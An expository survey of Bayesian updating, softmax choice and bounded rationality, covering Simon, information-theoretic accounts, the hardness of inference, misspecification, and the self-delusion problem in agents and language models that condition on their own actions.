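# Bayesian updating and softmax choice as models of boundedly rational artificial agents

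## Limited resources, beliefs and choice rules

Economists, psychologists and AI researchers use two mathematical rules, Bayesian updating and softmax choice, to model agents. An agent is anything that takes in observations and produces actions, such as a person, an animal or a trained neural network. Bayes' rule specifies how an agent revises its beliefs when it gets new evidence, and the softmax rule converts the values of the available options into probabilities of choosing them. Both are used to study bounded rationality, which means choosing as well as one can with limited information, time, memory or computation.

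### Expected utility and why it is out of reach

Bounded rationality departs from an older ideal, the agent that maximises expected utility. A utility is a number assigned to an outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a bet that loses €10 or wins €20 with equal chances. If utility is measured in euros, the bet's expected utility is ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the expected utility drops to 0, so a maximiser prefers the original bet. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that people choose as if they were maximising expected utility when their preferences among such bets meet three conditions. They must be able to rank every pair of bets without going in circles, must not regard any bet as infinitely better than another, and must not reverse a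 ranking when the same third bet is mixed into both sides.

For an agent that picks an action x and then sees an outcome y, the quantity to maximise is

EU(P) = Σₓ P(x) Σᵧ p(y | x) U(x, y)

where p(y | x) is the probability of the outcome given the action and U is the utility. P is the agent's policy, the probability with which it takes each action. In problems with many steps, a policy gives such probabilities for every situation the agent may meet. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, point out that this expression is linear in P, so some policy that always takes one action does at least as well as any mixture. The ideal agent never needs to randomise. A softmax agent nearly always does.

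Finding the best policy usually takes far too much computation. Chess has fixed rules and no hidden information, yet the minimax algorithm, which works back from the end of the game assuming best play on both sides, would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Russell and Subramanian (1995) observe in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that a program that eventually finds the right chess move may take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would therefore lose under tournament time limits.

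Planning problems often take the form of a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. If the agent knows those probabilities and rewards, efficient algorithms will find the best policy. In practice, agents usually have to learn the probabilities as they go or can see the state only in part, and Ortega and colleagues reported no efficient algorithms for solving these cases exactly.

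Leonard Savage, who gave the theory of subjective expected utility its standard form, saw a further difficulty in its assumption that an agent knows everything that follows logically from what it knows. To comply with the theory, someone asked to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could include the cost of thinking. He suspected, but could not prove, that trying to include it would lead to paradox.

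### What Simon meant by bounded rationality

The American social scientist Herbert Simon coined the term "bounded rationality". In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he proposed replacing the "global rationality of economic man" with behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have in the environments they live in.

The idea of bounded rationality came out of fieldwork. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled a mid-1930s study of Milwaukee playgrounds run jointly by the school board and the public works department. The two agencies kept quarrelling over how to divide money between maintenance and play supervision. According to Simon's economics books, they should have shifted money until the last dollar did equal good in both uses. They could not, because nobody could measure how spending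 affected results, and because one manager thought of a playground as a green space and the other as a place where children play under guidance. Simon wanted a theory for people who fall short of every requirement of the classical one: knowing all the alternatives, being able to work out their consequences, being certain how they will value those consequences now and later, and comparing them all on one scale.

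Simon proposed satisficing instead. The agent searches through the options one at a time and takes the first that reaches an aspiration level, a standard of "good enough" that rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are not. Simon tried a version of this on two middle-game chess positions. Eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. He looked only for a clearly winning position and examined only the lines relevant to it, which cut the number to fewer than 100.

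Simon also worked through the example of selling a house. A seller who knows the probability distribution of offers on every future day can calculate the best acceptance price for each day. A seller without that knowledge starts with a high price, watches the offers come in and adjusts the price until one is acceptable, "without ever making probability calculations". This second seller uses neither Bayes' rule nor softmax, whereas later theorists used both to build agents that face the same limits.

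Simon described two ways to make a hard decision manageable. One can find the optimum in a simplified world or a satisfactory answer in a more realistic one. He and his colleagues had used the first approach to plan factory production. They assumed that all costs were quadratic, which made the best decision rule linear and meant that it depended only on expected sales, not on the rest of the sales distribution. He thought neither approach was better in general. Models that use Bayes' rule or softmax mostly take the first approach too. The modeller gives the agent a manageable set of hypotheses or options, and the formula is exact within that set.

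### Two formulas and two jobs

Bayes' rule starts from a prior, the probability P(h) that the agent gives to each hypothesis h before it sees the evidence, and a likelihood, the probability P(d | h) that the hypothesis gives to the evidence d. The result is the posterior:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / Σₕ′ P(d | h′) P(h′)

If a slot machine is equally likely to have a payout rate of 80% or 20%, a single payout raises the probability that the rate is 80% from 0.5 to 0.8.

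The softmax rule starts from a default policy Q, the choice probabilities the agent has before it deliberates, and reweights them by value:

P(x) = Q(x) exp(βU(x)) / Σ_z Q(z) exp(βU(z))

The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the options' values affect the agent's choice. At β = 0 the agent follows its default policy Q, and at very large β it almost always takes the best option. With two options worth 1 and 0 and a uniform default, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99% at β = 5. Many authors leave out Q, which amounts to assuming that it is uniform. Some call the formula the Boltzmann or logit rule.

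To measure how far deliberation has moved an agent from its default, theorists use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The KL divergence of P from Q is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as P puts more probability on options to which Q gave little. It is measured in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms. Moving from an even choice between two options to a certain one gives a divergence of exactly 1 bit, while moving from 50–50 to 73–27, as in the example, gives about 0.16 bits.

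Bayes' rule and softmax have similar formulas, since both multiply a starting distribution by weights and rescale the result to sum to one. Bayes' rule determines an agent's beliefs but doesn't select an action. Softmax determines how the agent chooses, given values that can come from any source. An agent can therefore update its beliefs perfectly and still choose badly, or use softmax with beliefs that violate Bayes' rule.

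Many models use one formula for belief and another for choice, and the bandit problem shows how they fit together. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, the agent repeatedly chooses among options, or "arms", whose average rewards it can learn only by trying them. In a restless bandit, the averages also drift over time. A common model of belief here is the Kalman filter, a form of Bayesian updating that keeps a mean and a variance for each arm. After a payoff, the estimated mean moves part of the way towards it. The fraction is the agent's uncertainty (the variance of its estimate) divided by the sum of that uncertainty and the variance of the payoff noise. Suppose an agent expects 50 points from an arm, its uncertainty and the noise both have a variance of 16, and the arm pays 60. The fraction is one half, so the new estimate is 55. Bayesian updating provides only the estimates,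 and softmax converts them into choice probabilities. If the only other arm has an estimate of 50 and β is 0.2, the agent chooses the first arm 73% of the time.

*Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making* models learning and choice separately, combining two learning rules with four softmax-type choice rules to give eight models of people playing a four-armed bandit. The models with a Bayesian learner, a Kalman filter, consistently outperformed those with the delta rule, a simpler method that corrects an estimate by a fixed fraction of each error. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) applies the same pairing of Kalman filter and softmax to language models, and *Impaired Adaptive Learning in Chronic Pain Contributes to Apathy* fits a variant to a three-armed task.

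Researchers fit the belief-updating rule and the choice rule together, so a mistake in one can distort what they conclude about the other. For example, people tend to repeat their last choice regardless of its reward. Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues (2024) warn in *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners in Restless Bandit Problems* that if the choice rule has no term for this habit, a person who seeks out uncertain options can look indifferent or even averse to them. A good overall fit is therefore weak evidence for either rule alone.

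### Design, mechanism and "as if"

The claim that an agent "is Bayesian" or "follows softmax" can have three meanings, and evidence for one may not support another.

A model of a boundedly rational agent can be a claim about how an agent with a given task and resources ought to work. In *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, Ortega (2010) describes the classical design, which uses Bayesian probability for learning and expected utility for decisions, and identifies the prohibitive amount of computation it requires as one of its two main problems. A standard of good performance also differs from advice on how to meet it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws an analogy with arithmetic, where Peano's axioms define correct answers about the natural numbers, but nobody would teach children to add by starting from them. Similarly,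 exact Bayesian inference may be the right standard for judging an agent even if the agent should not attempt it.

A claim about mechanism describes the agent's internal processes, for example that it stores something that works as a prior and combines it with something that works as a likelihood. Psychologists who fit models to choices often hope to learn about these processes. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, describe model fitting as a way to probe the algorithms underlying behaviour. Claims about mechanism are easy to get wrong for neural networks. Many of them literally compute a softmax in their last layer, which is a fact about mechanism, but its inputs are scores for words or categories, and the formula doesn't make those scores utilities.

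The weakest claim is that the agent behaves as if it followed the formula. The economist Milton Friedman defended this way of theorising in 1953, arguing that a theory only needs to predict well enough for its purpose, even if its assumptions are unrealistic. This is a reasonable position for someone who only has to forecast an agent's choices, and it avoids much speculation about the agent's internal workings.

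Simon objected that such predictions are often too easy to satisfy. Utility maximisation predicts that demand curves slope downwards, and they do, but Gary Becker had shown that many other decision rules, some of them irrational, produce the same slope because a price change alters what people can afford. Simon added that economists need not rely on aggregate data alone when they can watch people make decisions, second by second. More generally, Ortega and colleagues note that for any policy, one can construct an objective that the policy optimises. An as-if fit is therefore almost uninformative if the modeller can choose the utilities after seeing the behaviour. It becomes informative when the utilities are fixed in advance, as points or money are in a bandit task, or when a model fitted to some choices predicts new ones.

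Tuzsus and colleagues fitted the same 21 combinations of learning rule and choice rule to the choices of 31 people and of recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from one step to the next. The networks were trained to collect reward and had no built-in Kalman filter. The best network reached human-level performance, but the fitted models showed that people were drawn towards uncertain arms and the networks were not. The models were therefore useful as a summary of behaviour, because they revealed a difference that was not visible in the scores. The researchers still had to examine the activity of the networks' internal units to find out how the networks chose.

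An agent can also be designed for a goal that it does not represent. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent and part of the problem its designer has to solve. A program can score well on that function without containing any utilities.

### Other accounts of limited agents

Metareasoning is the most direct way to account for the computation that thinking requires. The agent chooses the policy π that maximises U(π) − C(π), where C is a penalty for the computation needed to evaluate π. The statistician I. J. Good called this "type II" rationality. It is useful in practice, for instance for deciding how far ahead a chess program should look. As a definition of bounded rationality, however, it leads to a regress close to the paradox that Savage feared. The new problem is itself a maximisation, often harder than the original, and solving it takes computation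 that C leaves out.

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by applying optimality to programs. Given a particular machine and a set of environments, a bounded-optimal agent runs the program that scores best on average. The designer searches for that program, so the search uses none of the agent's resources. Suppose a mail sorter has three procedures for reading an address, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. If the next letter always arrives after 6 seconds, the best program runs only the 5-second procedure. By construction, some program always meets the standard, though finding it can be hard for a problem like chess.

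Researchers in the heuristics tradition, including Gerd Gigerenzer and Reinhard Selten, give up on general principles of optimality and study collections of simple rules. Their best evidence is that simple rules sometimes improve accuracy as well as save effort. When samples are small, counting the cues for and against a prediction can predict new cases more accurately than linear regression, even though regression weights are set to fit the data as closely as possible.

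Information-based accounts, which include much of the theory of softmax, keep an optimality principle but measure the effort of a decision differently, as the KL divergence between the agent's default policy and its final policy. The parameter 1/β sets the weight of each unit of divergence against utility. Ortega and colleagues avoid the regress by proposing that the agent doesn't reason about this effort. It samples options from its default policy, accepts or rejects each with a probability that depends on its utility, and stops when it accepts one or runs out of resources. Only an outside observer sees a trade-off between utility and information. They present this as a middle ground between theories built on optimisation and those that reject optimisation as misleading, and they note that the sampling procedure can be read as a randomised form of satisficing.

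The theory is general because it applies without any description of the agent's hardware. However, it assumes that every limit on the agent, whether of time, memory or attention, can be represented by the single number β, which is a strong assumption. A bounded-optimal design, by contrast, starts from a real machine and its running times. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knew the exact relation between their information costs and the time and memory a computer uses, so a value of β fitted to an agent's choices cannot be converted into seconds of computation.

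## Bayesian updating as a model of how an agent learns

### One update in full

Suppose an agent wants to learn how often a slot machine pays out. Each trial succeeds with the same unknown probability θ, regardless of earlier results. Before seeing any trials, the agent considers all values of θ between 0 and 1 equally plausible, so its prior is the uniform density p(θ) = 1. It then sees 7 successes in 10 trials.

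Any particular sequence of 7 successes and 3 failures has probability θ⁷(1 − θ)³, which is the likelihood. Multiplying it by a prior of 1 changes nothing, so the agent only has to rescale it to integrate to one:

∫₀¹ θ⁷(1 − θ)³ dθ = 7! × 3! / 11! = 1/1320

p(θ | data) = 1320 θ⁷(1 − θ)³

This posterior is a Beta(8, 4) distribution. A Beta(a, b) distribution has a density proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹ and a mean of a/(a + b), and the uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). To update, the agent adds the number of successes to a and failures to b. The mean of Beta(8, 4) is 8/12 = 2/3, which is also the probability the agent gives to a success on the eleventh trial. It is slightly below the observed frequency of 0.7 because the prior pulls it towards one half. The standard deviation, which measures how unsure the agent is about θ, falls from 0.29 to 0.13.

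### What the update captures

The posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the observed frequency, each weighted by the number of trials it represents. The uniform prior counts as two trials, so after seven successes in ten trials the posterior mean is (2/12) × 0.5 + (10/12) × 0.7 = 2/3. An agent that starts from Beta(50, 50), which counts as a hundred trials, has a posterior mean of only 57/110, or about 0.52, after the same ten trials.

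A Bayesian agent also gives less weight to unreliable evidence. In the earlier example of a machine with a payout rate of either 80% or 20%, seeing one payout raised the probability of the higher rate from 0.5 to 0.8. If the agent only hears of the payout from a friend who reports correctly 60% of the time, the likelihood of the report is 0.56 under the higher rate and 0.44 under the lower, and the probability of the higher rate rises only to 0.56.

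The steps get smaller as data accumulate. After n trials from a uniform prior, a new outcome y (1 for success, 0 for failure) moves the mean m to

m + (y − m)/(n + 3)

A success on the first trial moves the learner's estimate from 0.5 to 0.67. A success on the eleventh moves it only from 0.67 to 0.69, and after a thousand trials no single outcome can move it by more than about 0.001. The delta rule never settles in this way because it corrects a fixed fraction of the error on every trial. Settling is a mistake, however, if the success rate drifts. The Kalman filter for restless bandits allows for drift by adding uncertainty between trials, so its steps eventually stop shrinking. The filter follows Bayes' rule, as the first learner does, but assumes that the success rate can change.

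If the success rate is constant, the order of the observations doesn't matter. There are 120 ways to arrange 7 successes and 3 failures, and all of them lead to Beta(8, 4). A sequence is exchangeable if reordering it leaves its probability unchanged. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use a theorem by Bruno de Finetti that gives the converse. Under mild conditions, any system whose predictions treat a sequence as exchangeable predicts as if it had a prior over some hidden parameter and updated it by Bayes' rule, even if it stores neither a prior nor a parameter. This is an unusually strong form of the "as if" reading of the Bayesian model, because a researcher can check exchangeability from the system's predictions alone.

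Bayesian beliefs also have the martingale property: the belief an agent expects to hold after the next observation equals the belief it holds now. After 7 successes in 10 trials, the agent expects a success with probability 2/3, which would take its estimate to 9/13, and a failure with probability 1/3, which would take it to 8/13. The average is

2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 2/3

An agent that expects its estimate to rise on average should already have raised it. This average is weighted by the agent's own probabilities, so an observer who knows that the true rate is 0.9 expects the agent's estimate to rise, to about 0.68 after one more trial.

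Falck and colleagues state the property in terms of predictions. Given the data so far, the forecast for the next observation must equal the forecast for any later one. They illustrate it with a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a predictive model to generate results for the other 50. The generated results add no information beyond the model and the first 50 results, so the forecast for a patient, averaged over many simulated completions, should be the same as before the simulation. If it differs, the model's predictions have changed in response to its own output, which they call an "introspective hallucination".

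The same framework separates epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove, from chance. For the eleventh trial, the variance of the outcome is 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.222. Of this, 0.205 is the variance that would remain on average if the agent knew θ, and 0.017 comes from not knowing θ. More trials can reduce only the 0.017. An agent needs this split to decide whether more data is worth collecting, and can't get it from the forecast of 2/3 alone.

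### No action follows from a belief

Two agents with the same posterior, Beta(8, 4), can have reason to act differently if their payoffs differ. An agent that wins €1 for each success and loses €1 for each failure expects to gain 33 cents per trial, so it should play. An agent that wins €1 for each success but loses €3 for each failure expects to lose 33 cents per trial, so it should decline.

Bayes' rule takes the data as given. It doesn't specify which option to try next or when to stop collecting evidence, though these choices determine what an agent can learn. Thompson sampling and Bayes-optimal exploration add a rule for choosing actions.

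### The cost of exact inference

The Beta update needs only two counters because the prior and the likelihood have matching forms. Few problems have this property. An agent that reasons about 30 related yes-or-no questions, such as which parts of a machine have failed, faces about a billion possible combinations of answers. The denominator of Bayes' rule is a sum over every combination that fits the evidence.

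Computer scientists study this problem in Bayesian networks, which describe a set of variables by specifying how each depends on a few others. Exact inference in these networks is NP-hard. If a method could solve every case in polynomial time (a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size), then computers could also solve in polynomial time every problem whose solutions they can check in polynomial time. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

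Computing a probability, even approximately, can be at least as hard as deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a logical formula's variables satisfies it, which is a standard NP-hard problem. If each variable in a formula with many variables is set by a fair coin, the probability that the formula comes out true is above zero exactly when some assignment satisfies it. An estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of two, or even a thousand, of that probability would be enough to decide whether such an assignment exists, because the estimate would be zero only if the probability were zero.

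Approximation doesn't remove the difficulty in general. According to the textbook chapter *Probabilistic Inference*, estimating a posterior probability within a constant factor is NP-hard, and so is estimating it within an absolute error of less than 0.5. An agent that always answers 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5, so no efficient method can be expected to guarantee better accuracy than this blind guess on all networks.

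These results describe the worst case. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that exact inference becomes tractable when each variable has few possible values and the network has a low tree-width, which is roughly the number of variables a calculation has to handle together. If 30 yes-or-no variables form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, the agent can work through them one link at a time instead of considering all of the roughly one billion combinations. Researchers know less about the conditions that make approximate inference tractable. To explain how an "approximately Bayesian" agent copes, a modeller therefore also has to identify the structure in its environment that makes the approximation feasible.

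Some agents may not need the full posterior. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* points out that, under standard assumptions, a computer can sample quickly from some distributions whose probabilities it cannot compute quickly. This could help an agent that acts on a single hypothesis drawn from its posterior, but not one that has to average over all hypotheses.

### When no hypothesis is true

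Bayes' rule only moves probability among the hypotheses the agent started with. A hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, and the probabilities of the others sum to one even if all of them are false. Statisticians call a model misspecified when the truth is not among its hypotheses.

If the true payout rate is 60%, the earlier agent, which allows only for rates of 80% and 20%, eventually becomes virtually certain of 80%. This is because each payout multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by four, each failure divides them by four, and payouts outnumber failures in the long run. Of the two rates, 80% is the closer to the truth as measured by KL divergence. The agent goes on expecting 80 payouts in every hundred plays and getting about 60, because Bayes' rule does not include a check on whether either rate fits the data.

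If the true rate is 50%, the agent doesn't settle. Its odds depend on the difference between the numbers of payouts and failures, and after 100 plays a difference of about 10 is typical. That corresponds to odds of 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, in favor of whichever rate is ahead. The agent will later become nearly certain of the other rate. Some statisticians slow such swings by raising the likelihood to a power below one, which also brings Bayes' rule closer to softmax.

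*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses a condition called a "grain of truth" that rules out these failures. Let ρ(h) be the probability that the agent's mixture of hypotheses gives to a history h, and let ν(h) be the true probability of h. The condition requires a constant c > 0 such that ρ(h) ≥ cν(h) for every h. It holds whenever the agent gives the true hypothesis a positive prior, because c can be that prior. Under this condition, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one, even in a world whose future does not resemble its past.

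The condition is hard to meet for an agent that is small compared with its environment, and harder still if other agents in the environment are learning about the agent. To predict them, the agent needs hypotheses about learners whose hypotheses include the agent itself.

### The self-delusion problem

The data in these examples all came from outside the agent. An agent that acts also has its own choices as data, and has to decide what to learn from them. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a small game to show how an agent goes wrong if it treats its choices like any other observation.

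One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal chances. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, a the box that a player opens, and o the content. An expert who knows θ always opens the right box. Someone builds a probabilistic model from many recorded games by this expert:

P(θ = 1) = P(θ = 2) = 1/2

P(a | θ) = 1 if a = θ, and 0 otherwise

P(o = prize | θ, a) = 1 if a = θ, and 0 otherwise

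The model works perfectly for an observer watching the expert. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert opens box 1, the observer can infer that the prize is there before seeing inside.

Now an agent uses the model to play. It doesn't know θ, so it picks a box at random, as the model's prediction of 50–50 suggests, and gets box 1. If it conditions on this choice in the ordinary way, Bayes' rule gives

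P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

The agent becomes certain that the prize is in box 1 because it happened to choose box 1, so it predicts a prize with probability 1. It would have been equally certain of box 2 if it had chosen box 2, yet it wins only half the time. When it finds the frog, it has observed something to which it gave probability zero, so updating by Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero.

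The error lies in the factor P(a | θ). It describes the choices of an expert who sees where the prize is, while the agent's choice came from a random draw unconnected to θ. The remedy is to treat the action as an intervention, an idea from the theory of causation developed by Judea Pearl and others. Writing do(a) for "the agent sets the action to a", one replaces P(a | θ) by a probability Q(a) that is the same for both values of θ, and it cancels:

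P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (Q(a) × 1/2) / (Q(a) × 1/2 + Q(a) × 1/2) = 1/2

The predicted chance of a prize follows by averaging over the two arrangements:

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

The agent still learns from the result. Ortega and colleagues write that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". If the agent opens box 1 and finds the frog, the likelihood of that observation is 0 under θ = 1 and 1 under θ = 2, so it correctly concludes that the prize is in box 2.

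To treat its action as an intervention, an agent must know what causes what. Suppose the rules change so that the prize goes into whichever box the player names. The action now comes before θ, and the same calculation with do(a) correctly makes the agent certain of the prize's location. The joint probabilities of θ, a and o could be identical in the two games, so the agent could not tell the games apart from recorded play, however much it had.

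The error compounds over repeated choices. Ortega and colleagues modelled a noisy expert playing a five-armed bandit in which the best arm pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. If an agent conditions on its own pulls as if they were the expert's, each pull multiplies the odds that the chosen arm is best, relative to any other arm, by six. A missing payoff divides those odds by only three, so they double even when the arm pays nothing.

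Each method had three runs of 20 rounds. When the agent conditioned on its actions, it ended up mainly on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. In one of these, it pulled the same poor arm 19 times and collected five rewards. When it treated its actions as interventions, it explored more and was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs. Six short runs only illustrate the point, but the factors of six and three explain the results.

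### The Bayesian control rule

The correction predates its application to sequence models. *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (Ortega and Braun, 2009) introduces it with the example of a statistician who fits a model to data and then uses the model to simulate more data. She would never treat the simulated data as evidence. But suppose the source of the original data then produces new data in response to her simulated data. She needs the simulated data to interpret the response, so she has to condition on them when computing the response's likelihood, without treating them as evidence themselves.

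To build an agent on this principle, a designer lists the environments the agent might face. For each environment m, the designer supplies a prior P(m), a model of what the agent would observe there, and a policy suited to it. The Bayesian control rule gives the probability of the next action as

P(aₜ₊₁ | do(a₁…aₜ), o₁…oₜ) = Σₘ P(aₜ₊₁ | m, history) P(m | do(a₁…aₜ), o₁…oₜ)

The agent updates its belief about m only when an observation arrives:

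P(m | do(a₁…aₜ), o₁…oₜ) ∝ P(oₜ | m, history, aₜ) × P(m | do(a₁…aₜ₋₁), o₁…oₜ₋₁)

The history in the likelihood includes past actions because the agent's observations depend on them. The likelihood does not include the probability that policy m would have chosen those actions. To act, the agent can draw one m from its posterior and follow the corresponding policy for one step, which is a form of Thompson sampling.

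Ortega and Braun (2010), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, derive the rule from a requirement on the designer's side. The ideal agent for environment m is the one made for it, with distribution Pₘ over actions and observations. The designer doesn't know m and wants a single agent R that stays as close as possible to the ideal one on average. Closeness here means a small KL divergence, also called relative entropy. For a single step x, the quantity to minimise is

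Σₘ P(m) KL(Pₘ ‖ R) = constant − Σₓ [Σₘ P(m) Pₘ(x)] log R(x)

The constant doesn't depend on R, and the remaining term is a cross-entropy, which is smallest when R(x) equals the expression in square brackets. The best compromise is therefore the weighted average of the specialised agents. In the prize game, one specialist opens box 1 and the other opens box 2. The compromise opens each box with probability one half, which gives an average divergence of 1 bit. An agent that opened box 1 with probability 0.9 would have an average divergence of about 1.7 bits.

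Over many steps, the weights in this average become posterior probabilities, whose form depends on how the designer treats past actions. If actions count as ordinary data, the weights are proportional to P(m) times the probabilities of all past actions and observations under m. This is the standard Bayesian mixture, which leads to self-delusion. If past actions count as interventions, their probabilities drop out of the weights while those of the observations remain, and the unique solution is the Bayesian control rule.

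Ortega and Braun prove that the agent's policy converges to the right one if the set of possible environments is finite and includes the true one, and two further conditions hold. First, the accumulated evidence for or against each environment must stay within a bounded distance of its average. Second, if two environments look the same to an agent that follows the policy for one of them, their policies must eventually agree. Without the second condition, the agent could keep using the wrong policy without ever seeing evidence against it.

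The control rule avoids self-delusion, but it isn't the best possible way to learn. Ortega and Braun describe two environments in which a reward requires k identical actions in a row, all A in one environment and all B in the other. An agent that plans its learning can try A k times and then know which environment it is in. An agent following the control rule chooses A or B at random, with equal probability, at each step until it happens to produce the right run, which takes on the order of 2ᵏ steps, or about a million for k = 20. The rule also has the computational demands of Bayesian inference, and it assumes that the designer can work out a good policy for each environment in advance, which is often intractable in itself.

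### When the distinction makes no difference

Conditioning and intervening differ only by the factor P(a | θ, history), the probability that the modelled actor would choose action a, given the history, if the hidden fact were θ. If that probability is the same for every θ not yet ruled out, the factor cancels and both methods give the same posterior.

This happens in the prize game if the agent sees θ before choosing. It happens approximately when observations are rich enough to reveal the hidden fact. For example, if a driver's camera shows everything the expert reacted to, the expert's choices add little information. Ortega and colleagues expect many practical domains to be like this.

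In most textbook models of learning agents, the agent is not part of the probabilistic model. Its actions select which distribution the next observation comes from, and it updates on the observation alone. The Beta update and the Kalman filter for bandits work like this, so neither is open to self-delusion. Ortega and Braun explain that self-delusion arises when an agent is uncertain about which policy it should follow and resolves that uncertainty while it acts.

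### Self-delusion in sequence models

Systems trained to predict recorded behaviour are vulnerable to the problem because the people whose behaviour was recorded knew things that the record leaves out. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the preceding text. When it generates text, the preceding text includes its own earlier output.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has to name the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". When a human writes that Maxwell is the author, the sentence is good evidence that he is, since the writer probably checked. The model may then treat its own guess as evidence and make further false statements based on it.

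One experiment tested the idea with a small transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, on a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five had random settings. The training games came from experts who knew the whole code and always opened the lock. The model could learn the ten fixed settings but had no way to know the other five. It nonetheless learned that the lock opens once the player has flipped the late switches.

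The researchers measured delusion as the KL divergence between the model's predictions of success and the true frequencies. This fell from 1.39 after training on expert games to 0.18 after further training on the model's own attempts, labelled with their real outcomes. Accuracy at opening the lock hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because the extra training corrected what the model expected from its actions but gave it no way to know the five random settings.

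A larger model or more expert recordings would not have helped, because the recordings support the false inference. Ortega and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, in which the model chooses an action, an expert says what they would have done in that position, and training adjusts the model towards the expert's choice. An expert must be present during training, and when Ortega and colleagues wrote, it was an open problem how to get the same result from recordings alone. Douglas and colleagues avoid the need for an expert by letting the model act and observe what happens.

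*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) discusses a similar case, in which a system learns to drive from recordings that include the dashboard. A hazard on the road makes the driver brake, braking turns on an indicator light, and the driver keeps braking while the hazard lasts. The system may learn to brake whenever the light is on, and so treat its own last action as a reason to repeat it.

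Recent experiments show that a language model's own output affects what it writes next, in ways that resemble self-delusion. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more mistakes in long tasks when earlier turns contain mistakes. Inserting more errors into the history further reduced accuracy at the hundredth turn. Among models that don't reason at length before answering, larger ones were no less susceptible. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) placed a "yes" or "no" in a model's own earlier turn and measured how the odds of its answer to a different question changed. The earlier answer shifted the later one even though the conversation contained no request for consistency.

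Self-delusion is a natural explanation. In human writing, several mistakes on a page suggest a careless author, so a good predictor should expect more of them. The author's competence corresponds to the hidden prize. However, the experimenters wrote some of these errors and answers into the history themselves, and a model that continued any pattern in its input would behave in much the same way. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the effect of identical text when the model treats the text as its own and when it attributes it to someone else.

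*Contextual Drag* (2026) makes the simple version of the explanation less likely. It studied models that had a faulty draft solution in their context and had correctly judged it to be wrong. If the draft misled them only by counting as evidence for its own correctness, this judgement should have removed the effect. On the arithmetic puzzle Game of 24, Nemotron models did partly recover, and some did better than without any draft. Other models, GPT-OSS-20B in particular, still performed much worse, even though they had recognised the error.

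### Agents that learn from their own choices

Meulemans and colleagues model agents as "embedded" Bayesians, which treat themselves as part of the world they are learning about. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent's policy, and the agent updates on its actions as well as its observations.

Their main reason is that some environments contain agents similar to the one making the choice. For example, an AI system might play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The copy runs the same decision procedure, so the agent's choice to cooperate is good evidence that the copy will cooperate too. An agent that treats its choice as an intervention ignores this evidence and defects.

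This doesn't contradict the analysis of the prize game. There, the agent went wrong because its model attributed its choice to an expert who could see the prize. If the model had correctly described the agent as choosing at random, P(a | θ) would have been one half for both boxes, and ordinary conditioning would have left the belief at one half. Self-delusion is thus a form of misspecification in which the agent's false hypothesis is about itself. With an accurate model of itself, an agent can safely condition on its actions when it forms beliefs. Evidential and causal decision theory disagree on a separate question, whether the agent should also choose actions based on what those actions would be evidence of. Meulemans and colleagues adopt evidential decision theory.

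An accurate self-model is hard to guarantee because the agent's hypotheses have to include a process as complicated as the agent itself. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study an idealised agent that predicts its actions and observations together, using a prior over all patterns that a computer program could generate, a class that excludes the agent's own way of choosing. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the agent's predictions fail to converge even in an environment that only repeats each action back as the next observation.

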